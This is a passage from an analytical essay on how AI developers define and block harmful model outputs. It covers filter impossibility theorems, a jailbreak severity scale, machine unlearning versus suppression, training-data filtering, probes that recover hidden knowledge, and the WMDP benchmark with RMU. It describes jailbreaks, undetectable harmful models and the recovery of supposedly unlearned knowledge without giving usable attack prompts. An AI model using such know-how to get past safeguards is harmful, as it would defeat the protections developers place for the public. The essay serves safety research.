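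The theorem concerns the worst case and leaves a lot of room for useful filters. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory, or to real answers, which have limited length. They argue that checking what programs do is also very hard in practice, and give virus detection as an example. That seems right, but people still find antivirus software useful.

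Even for ideal machines, the theorem doesn't imply that any particular program is hard to judge, and it doesn't rule out a filter whose errors all go one way. A filter that blocks every program it can't prove safe will never let a forbidden one through, though it will block many good ones. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 is a looser version of the same tradeoff.

The argument also has little bearing on ordinary prose. The 2024 version concludes that deciding whether to censor text by its meaning is undecidable, but this holds only because "text" includes programs. Deciding whether a sentence gives 7481 as the vault code may be difficult for a classifier, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

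Glukhov and colleagues have a second result that does cover answers of limited length. They assume that the model can express its answer in any code the user specifies, and that the filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which codes the user can read. Any permitted text might then stand for a forbidden one, so a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing. They note that this result wouldn't strictly apply to a filter that considers the request and answer together, such as an exchange classifier.

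In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on filters that see both the request and the answer. They assume that there are cryptographic puzzles that take a known amount of computing time to solve. Under that assumption, for any model there is a second model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. The proof shows that such a model is possible, but doesn't show that any model in use behaves this way.

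Ball and colleagues also say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. They are more worried about answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. An effect rule has to deal with many such cases.

These theorems rule out a filter that is certain to catch every harmful program and pass every harmless one, however well it is trained. A provider can still measure how often its filter fails and make failures rarer. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and also use access controls and monitor users.

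### Harm relative to a baseline

An effect rule compares what someone can do with an answer to what they could have done without it. The difference is the capability gain, or uplift. Measuring it requires a baseline, which changes quickly in cybersecurity.

Anthropic built this comparison into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it published in July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to develop it. The scale rates jailbreaks rather than single answers, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four factors:

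- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy to use it is. The gain counts for less if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

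Anthropic shows the effect of the baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had identified the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model identifies the same flaw today, the rating is zero because "the baseline moved" and every scanner already detects it.

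### When the date and the reader matter

This seems right as a measure of how much difference a model makes. It would be strange to treat a fact in every textbook as a dangerous secret, and export-control law has an exemption for published information. But it means that nobody can permanently label an answer harmful. A set of forbidden answers from 2021 would now include some that give attackers nothing, and a model that refused to give those would look safer when it was only less useful. Testers would have to record the date of each judgement and what other tools could do at the time.

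A moving baseline also creates a problem when several developers use it. Anthropic's baseline includes comparable tools that other companies have released. If one company releases a model that can find a new class of flaw, a rival's model that finds the same flaws soon provides no capability gain over the baseline. Each later developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, even as the tools available to attackers keep improving. An effect rule applied to one model at a time can't prevent this, because the harm comes from the first release and from whatever becomes normal after it.

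The baseline also depends on the reader. Anthropic gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI applies its "High" risk level to helping a novice pursue a known pathogen, and reserves "Critical" for helping an expert pursue a new one. A clear explanation of a standard laboratory technique might help a novice a good deal without adding anything to what a virologist can do. Even public information can matter to someone who didn't know where to look, as Bostrom's attention hazards suggest.

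OpenAI already varies what Astra will say depending on the user. Users under 18 get stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders, and Astra behaves more cautiously with accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. A programme called Daybreak Blue gives selected organizations more help with defensive security. It raises Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on requests for code showing that a flaw is exploitable.

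This brings back much of the difficulty of judging requests, since the developer again has to find out who is asking. Answers also carry a further risk because they can be kept after the conversation ends. A verified defender can forward exploit code to a colleague or have it stolen, and it then reaches people to whom OpenAI would never have given it.

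## Harm defined by the training documents

Filters on requests and answers leave the model's weights unchanged, so they offer no protection once somebody else has a copy. A data-centred definition instead names a set of training documents and requires the model to be as it would have been if it had never been trained on them.

The idea came from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, and engineers wanted to honour such requests without discarding a model also trained on thousands of other people's data. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers and researchers still disagree about how the rule applies to trained models.

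### Matching a retrained model

Retraining the model without the documents meets the definition but takes a great deal of computation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a method called SISA, which divides the training data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model so that a deletion requires less retraining. Even SISA takes too much computation to use on a large language model.

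Most methods therefore adjust the existing weights and try to get close to what retraining would have produced. "Close" needs a careful definition because training is partly random. Two runs on the same documents, in a different order, give slightly different weights, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out a standard version from earlier work. An algorithm U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning, for a given training algorithm A, if the following holds for every dataset D, every forget set S within D and every set of outcomes R:

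Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] + δ

- D is the full training set, S is the set of documents to forget, and D ∖ S is everything else.
- A(D) is the original model, and A(D ∖ S) is a model retrained without the forget set.
- U(A(D), S, D) is the model that the unlearning algorithm produces from the original model, the forget set and the training data.
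- R is any collection of possible weights, such as all those with which a model answers "7481" when someone asks for the vault code. Pr[… ∈ R] is the probability that a procedure produces weights in that collection.
- ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The number e is about 2.718, so e^ε is 1 when ε is 0 and about 1.105 when ε is 0.1.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of that ratio.

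If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 20% of retrained models fall in R, then between 17.2% and 23.1% of unlearned models must fall in R. If ε and δ are both zero, retraining and unlearning must produce every kind of model equally often, which is called exact unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues give a more general form, in which researchers can choose any measure of distance between the two distributions and any tolerance. The measure can compare the models' weights or only their behaviour on some set of prompts. Every version uses a model retrained without the forget set as the standard of comparison.

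The inequalities have no term for what the documents contain or whether it is dangerous. They also compare procedures, not individual models, which is one reason outsiders have trouble checking a claim of deletion.

### The vault after deletion

In the vault example, D contains the memo, the handbook and the brochure, and S contains only the memo. A model retrained without the memo can still infer the code from the other two documents. Suppose 60% of retrained models output the code when asked. With the same ε and δ as before, at least 53% of the unlearned models must also output it, so an unlearning algorithm whose models never did would fail the definition.

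This result makes little sense for a bank that wants to protect its money, but it would suit an employee named in the memo who only wants that deleted.

Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorization score to measure how much depends on a single example. The score is the probability that a model gets the example right after training on it, minus the probability that it gets it right without training on it. If 95% of models trained on everything give the code, and 60% of those trained without the memo do, the memo's score is 0.35. If the handbook's hint were so easy that 95% of models worked out the code without the memo, the score would be zero, and an algorithm could leave the model's answer unchanged. Examples with high scores tend to be unusual, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "chair".

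Deleting a training document is most effective when its content appears only once and can't be guessed. Dangerous science often doesn't meet these conditions, since many papers and textbooks may cover the same material.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues call the (ε, δ) goal "untraining", because it reverses the effect of training on particular examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the concept or behaviour that the examples represent. In their sketch of a definition, S_full is the set of all examples in D that capture some behaviour B. The developer supplies a forget set S of representative examples from S_full, but perhaps not all of them. The unlearning algorithm must produce a model indistinguishable from A(D ∖ S_full), a model trained without any example of B.

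They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of shapes that has many circles and few stars. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles, because it learned about circles from the rest of the dataset, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong.

In the vault example, S_full might contain both the memo and the handbook, since both describe the code. A model retrained without either would hold the fact that the bank was founded in 1847, but nothing in particular would lead it to reverse the number. Unlearning could therefore protect the code even though untraining the memo could not.

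Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a forget set S containing only some of the examples doesn't pick out a unique behaviour B. The memo is an example of a text about the vault code, but also of a text about the bank's security and of a message between staff. A model that forgot all messages between staff would also forget the lunch rota. A better algorithm can't solve this, because nothing in the memo shows which concept the bank had in mind, so somebody has to specify it.

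Existing methods also generalize badly from incomplete forget sets. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on removing corrupted data in which untraining algorithms failed "catastrophically" when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. Some abilities may also have no sensible S_full. An image model could learn to detect edges from almost any picture, so Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such abilities from their definition.

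### The dispute over the word

In a position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Yoon and colleagues propose reserving the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues call the same thing "untraining".

| Aim | Term in Yoon and colleagues | Term in Triantafillou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Match a model retrained without the named documents | Machine unlearning | Untraining |
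| Remove a whole concept, given only some examples of it | Needs a different term | Unlearning |
| Stop the model from giving certain answers | Suppression, refusal or editing, depending on the method | Neither |

Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers often promise the first aim but test for the third. In a common test, researchers question the model about the forget set and count wrong answers or refusals as success. Suppose a company trains a model on another developer's worked maths solutions without permission, and later has to unlearn them. The model would pass the test if it refused those particular problems. But if it kept the general maths skill it gained from the solutions, their influence would remain, and a model retrained without them would lack that skill.

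One objection is that people mostly care about what a model reveals, so stopping it from revealing harmful knowledge should be enough. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often enough, but want researchers to call it something else. They would also accept labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each came with a stated guarantee. Triantafillou and colleagues are less keen on a similar pair, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether the labels describe the algorithm's input or its output.

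Both groups agree that the choice of word matters less than naming the model that the result should match. For dangerous knowledge, the broader aim is closer to what people want, since they seldom worry about a single document. The narrower aim, however, gives developers a target they can write down. Currently, an announcement that a model has "unlearned" bioweapons could refer to any row of the table.

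### What the remaining documents imply

Bogen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of target to explain why deletion so often falls short. Observed information is data that the model explicitly receives during training, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. Latent information is what the model can derive from patterns it has learned, even though the training data doesn't state it. If one document says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though this could be wrong because he might join by video. Higher-order concepts are complex combinations of observed and latent information, such as gravity, Spider-Man or the ability to reason mathematically. Bogen and colleagues admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts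 is somewhat arbitrary.

The memo makes the vault code observed information. Without the memo, the code is still latent in the handbook and the brochure.

A developer can search a dataset for observed information and delete it. But nobody fully understands how observed information gives rise to latent information, so a developer can't tell exactly which documents to delete to prevent a given answer. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but did include people's own photographs of the character. It still produces a recognizable Mickey Mouse when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

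Deleting more documents also removes harmless knowledge. To be sure of removing Spider-Man from a model, a developer might have to delete documents about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. Similarly, someone could use school chemistry to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but Bogen and colleagues think that removing all school chemistry would probably be excessive.

Suppression has the opposite weakness: it can stop an answer while leaving the information in the weights. That would probably not satisfy a law that requires a company to remove someone's data. A filter also has to recognize what it blocks, so a bank that filters out 7481 has to store 7481 in the filter. But sometimes the law requires only suppression. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

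### Filtering before training

A developer who removes documents before training gets exactly the model that unlearning is meant to approximate, A(D ∖ S). Filtering experiments therefore show how much a data-centred rule can achieve when a developer follows it perfectly.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the largest open experiment of this kind. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. To find documents related to biological threats, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. They flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. A stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final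 stage and cleared about half. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but relatively harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, against 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this second version, and showed no clear loss on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

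Filtering also survived further training much better than the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. When they trained the models further on unrelated text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models also held up through 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training for a determined attacker. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

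The success doesn't contradict Bogen and colleagues, because the filter was broad. It removed a twelfth of the documents, many of them presumably harmless, including much of what a model might have used to infer the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing this much data could have effects that standard tests don't detect. Their models were also weak by the standards of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a far more capable model could fill in the gaps by reasoning.

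### Filtering parts of documents

A harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from fragments in otherwise English documents. They tried removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Testing this on dangerous knowledge would have required larger models than they could train, so they tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology.

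The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. Filtering its training data by token left it predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With filtering by document, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion weights is still small. The token filter slightly reduced performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

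Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with an unlearning method called RMU. To recover its medical ability, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much further training as the unlearned model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, though the two experiments used different subjects, model sizes and comparison methods.

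After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. This counts against the worry that a model may need to know about a danger in order to refuse to discuss it. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model simply learned to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. Filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers might have trouble setting different rules for different dangerous subjects.

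Their classifier looks for text about medicine, but they want to find text that makes a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that these can differ, because some text improves an ability without mentioning the subject. This may matter a good deal for hacking, which depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. The model solved 81% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The cuts eliminated less than a fifth of the uncut version's gain over K3. Moonshot built the new model by training K3 further, so the cuts couldn't remove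 what K3 had already learned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no particular fact and could come from anywhere in the training data.

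Some developers filter training documents for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit material before training, and leaving filters tailored to "individual harms" for later.

### When the missing text is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no combination of methods resisted an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

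O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find the missing text with a search tool, a person could too, so the model probably adds little. This seems too optimistic if the person can't understand what they find. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs a model only to explain the difficult parts.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a model without dual-use material and keep that material in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. For example, the model could consult dual-use papers when helping a trusted virologist.

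## Harm defined by the facts a model holds

Deleting a document from the training data may not stop a model from acquiring a fact in another way. A proposition-centred definition covers the fact itself, such as that the vault's code is 7481, however the model acquires it.

Writing that rule down is easy. It is harder to say what it takes for a network of numbers to hold it.

### What it is to hold a fact

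Researchers often say that a language model knows something if it completes a sentence correctly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that the result can depend on the sentence. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, and a wordier version of the same sentence with Hamburg. They looked to philosophy for something firmer and adapted five accounts of human knowledge to language models:

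- **True belief.** The fact is true, and the model has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives. The model must also believe everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Justified true belief.** The fact is true, the model believes it, and researchers can find at least a partial rationale for the belief.
- **Knowledge as basic.** The model includes the fact in its "knowledge bank". On an extreme reading, a model knows whatever it outputs.
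- **Intellectual virtue.** The fact is true, and the model believes it because of a process that aims only at truth.
- **Successful prediction.** The model probably has a true belief in the fact and in its relevant consequences.

Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered that they are, and that they have fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore didn't qualify as knowing that platypuses are mammals under the first account, although it did under the second and the fifth. Experts also disagree about whether current language models know anything at all. In a survey of 105 people, 54% of the philosophers said that the models don't, compared with 31% of the computer scientists.

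For a safety rule, "holding" a fact should mean something weaker than knowing it on any of these accounts, roughly that the model contains the information in a form somebody could use. A burglar can use the code 7481 whether or not the model has a good reason for believing it. The demand for consistency is a worse problem, because a model could satisfy the safety rule by being confused. If it gave the code as 7481 but also believed that all the bank's codes have five digits, it would not know the code on the first account, but a burglar could still open the vault with it.

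The simplest test of whether a model holds a fact is whether it answers correctly, but this test can give the wrong result. A model trained to refuse may hold a bank's four-digit code and decline to give it, and a model that has never encountered the bank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code.

A stricter test counts a model as holding a fact only if it answers correctly under every wording of the question. This excludes most lucky guesses and is a sensible standard for giving a model credit. It is the wrong standard for a ban, because a model that gives the code in response to one phrasing in a hundred would not count as holding it. A ban has to apply if any phrasing reliably gets the code out.

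### Ranking answers and reading them from inside

A third test is whether the model ranks true answers above false ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a formula. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the vault, its code and 7481. For one wording q of the question, the score is

K_q = (1 / |Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)], summed over every pair (a, ã) in Ω

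and the overall score K is the average of K_q over all wordings.

- a is a correct answer, in any phrasing, and ã is a plausible wrong one.
- Ω is the set of all such pairs, and |Ω| is the number of pairs.
- S is a scoring function, which uses the model to rate an answer to the question.
- 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

K is therefore the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The formula is useful because K depends on the choice of scoring function, S. An external scoring function uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to text. An internal one can use the model's activity as it processes the question and answer, which gives a fourth test, whether somebody can read the fact from that activity. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal function gives a clearly higher average K than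 every external one.

They illustrate this with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model Gemma 2 9B produced these results:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
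| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by how likely the model is to write them, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8, or 0.375. When they are ranked by the internal score, both correct answers rank above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. Someone who only asked the model the question would probably conclude that it did not know the answer.

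The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on other questions to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 of the model's own answers and added the right one if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

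These models had not undergone unlearning, so the gap existed before any attempt to hide knowledge. That is fairly strong evidence that a model can hold a fact even when it fails to give it as an answer. But the experiment used only one wording of each question, because scoring so many answers takes a lot of compute, and it covered only short facts with a single right answer. The probe also ranks answers that someone has to supply. That would be alarming for a four-digit code, since a person could list every possibility, but much less so for a long laboratory procedure, since they would already need the right answer to include it.

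A rule based on K would also need a threshold. If a model has a K of 0.99 for the vault code, the right code outranks about 99% of the other 9,999, so only about a hundred wrong codes come before it and a burglar could try them all. A K of 0 would be no safer, since the right code would always come last and anyone who noticed could try the codes in reverse order. For a model that lacks facts of this kind, K should average about 0.5.

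### Many requests, one body of knowledge

The main argument for targeting facts is that there are fewer of them than ways to ask for them. A burglar can ask a model for a vault code in a story, in a riddle or while posing as the bank manager, and every successful attempt produces the same four digits. A model trained to refuse has to recognize each version of the request, but if it didn't hold the code, the wording wouldn't matter.

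Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made this argument about jailbreaks in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* and tested whether removal extends to knowledge that the training examples don't cover. They took 200 harmful requests from a standard collection, put a random half in the training set and kept the rest for testing. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with several methods, including their own, Safe Unlearning, which makes the harmful answers in the training set less probable and refusals more probable while preserving helpful answers to harmless questions. The training included no jailbreak prompts.

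The table shows the share of the unseen requests that got a harmful reply, as judged by a separate classifier. Each model has two columns, one for ten handwritten jailbreaks and one for an automated attack that keeps revising its prompts.

| Training | Mistral, handwritten | Mistral, automated | Llama, handwritten | Llama, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues only | 74.2% | 73% | 67.8% | 80% |
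| Refusal training | 27.3% | 65% | 54.3% | 69% |
| Circuit breaking | 7.4% | 19% | 3.9% | 7% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 26% | 0.8% | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues' headline result, a fall in attack success from over 70% to under 10%, holds for the handwritten jailbreaks but not for every attack. Even so, their method achieved a great deal with 100 examples, and refusal training on the same requests achieved much less. The researchers suggest this is because harmful answers to quite different requests lie close together on a map of the model's internal states, while jailbreak versions of a request lie far from the original. Some answers also share steps, such as using a false identity.

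The results are good for safety, but they weaken the claim that the models lost facts. The theft and bomb-making in the title illustrate the problem, although the real training set was a mixture. Facts about stealing don't include facts about explosives, so if a method removed only the facts in its training examples, the model should have kept most of what it needed for the other hundred requests. A drop this wide looks more like suppression of a whole class of text. After training, even stock phrases such as "Here's a plan" became improbable at the start of a harmful answer.

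Zhang and colleagues measured unlearning by how improbable harmful answers had become, which doesn't show whether the model still held the facts. They also use "harmful knowledge" very broadly, to include anything a model needs for a harmful response, such as a racist joke. Their method worked less well when the harmful content could take many forms. A persuasive article denying a historical atrocity, for example, can be written in countless ways, whereas a vault code can be stated in more or less one.

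Later findings also suggest that these methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Reviewing the field in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) note that researchers have often recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with further training, and that substantial information may remain in the weights. The quick loss of circuit breaking's effect in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment also supports this reading. I still think removing a fact would defeat every disguise, but these methods probably don't remove it.

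### A list that nobody can publish

A developer who wants to remove dangerous facts from a model must first identify them, but a good list of those facts would itself be dangerous, as a list of nuclear secrets would be. Even a list of published facts would create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it would show people which facts are dangerous.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by testing for less dangerous facts that tend to accompany the dangerous ones. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them by working out what an attacker would need to learn at each stage, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The questions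 cover precursors, neighbours or components of the hazardous information. In the vault example, a proxy question might ask when the bank was founded.

Each question has four possible answers, and the model's choice is the one it assigns the highest probability. This is a small version of the ranking test, with one wording and three wrong answers.

WMDP deliberately leaves out a lot. Li and colleagues dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls. They mostly avoided defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because losing it would make a model less useful to people preventing harm. They also limited what they included about releasing pandemic pathogens. WMDP therefore tests facts close to the sensitive ones it excludes, so a model could in principle pass the test and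 still hold more dangerous knowledge.

Li and colleagues checked for this with 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the use of proxies, but the test covered only one model and one unlearning method. The private questions were written by the same process as the public ones, and the forget set included papers that the public questions were based on, so the two sets may be more alike than a public proxy and a secret fact usually are.

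The unlearning method was RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² over harmless text

Here t is a token, and M_old(t) and M_new(t) are the original and altered models' internal activity on that token at one layer. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, and c sets its size. The first term pushes the altered model's activity on hazardous text towards something meaningless, and the second keeps its activity on harmless text as it was. α sets the balance between the two terms.

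RMU cut Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. If the model guesses at random whenever it lacks a fact, its biology scores imply that it held about 52% of the facts before RMU and 8% after. That 8% would be around 100 forbidden facts, and a strict proposition-centred rule allows none. However, some of the model's correct answers may come from clues in the answer options, a problem O'Brien and colleagues found with this test.

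Li and colleagues also trained probes to find the right answers in the altered models' internal activity, which did only slightly better than chance. This is better evidence that the facts were removed than a low test score, although another kind of probe might still find them. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that much of the effect of such methods comes from noise that the altered model adds when it detects a hazardous context. If so, the method disrupts the use of the facts but may leave them in the weights.

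Researchers still use WMDP in this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU's as evidence for a new unlearning method.

### Skills and toxic language

Fierro and colleagues set aside what philosophers call knowledge-how, such as a safecracker's ability to open a vault without knowing the code, because it concerns performing an action and not whether a statement is true. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. A piece of knowledge may be fairly localized in a model, but a capability comes from combining many pieces, often from different subjects, and each piece may be harmless.

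The problem is clearest in cybersecurity. About 44% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions require the model to interpret code or network data. A list of facts could not replace these questions, because the answer depends on the example and an attacker can always bring a new one. To find a flaw in a program written next year, a model will need general skill in reading code.

Li and colleagues partly accept this. They say a model with a high WMDP score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may lack the reasoning ability to put the facts together. But they think a model with a low score probably can't help much, because an attacker needs the facts as well as the skill. They also tried to include some practical biology know-how, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment. They argue that even if equipment and materials are the real obstacles to making a biological weapon, some knowledge helps people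 get past them.

This reply is reasonable for biology, where an attacker may depend on specific facts about a pathogen, but weak for hacking. Moonshot's model, for example, kept most of its hacking ability after the company cut material on cyberattacks from its training.

Toxic language fits the definition even less well, since an insult need not state any fact. Atil and colleagues used four models with 7 or 8 billion weights to test whether the same kind of unlearning works for both hazardous knowledge and toxic language. An objective designed for hazardous knowledge, similar to RMU's, reduced toxic output by only 2–3%. They then designed an objective for toxicity, which reduced toxic output by 6–24%.

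The second objective acts on several layers at once. Atil and colleagues found that the internal pattern associated with toxic text changes a lot from one layer to the next, so countering it at only one layer has little effect. Earlier research found that factual recall follows a more regular route through the network.

Their method for dangerous knowledge was a variant of RMU that compares the directions of internal activity instead of distances, and adjusts α during training. They scored it by multiplying a measure of forgetting by a measure of retained general knowledge. It beat the older methods on three models, scoring 0.33 to 0.43, though the unaltered models already scored about 0.28 to 0.30. On Llama it scored zero, which on this scale suggests general knowledge no better than guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two problems differ than that anyone has solved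 the problem of dangerous knowledge. A developer who wants to prevent both bomb recipes and abuse will probably need a list of facts for the recipes and a rule about answers for the abuse.

### Losing useful facts

Even when the danger lies in facts, removing them can damage related knowledge. RMU barely changed Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

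Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for losses that standard tests miss. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well, the altered model answers badly, and the forget set doesn't answer. They tested four unlearning methods with two sets of questions.

For the first set, they took keywords from the forget set and generated harmless questions about them. If a harmful text mentioned mixing two chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete reply. None of the original models' answers got a 1. After unlearning, between 31.7% and 75.2% of answers did, depending on the method, with RMU at 45.7%. One RMU model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to other sciences.

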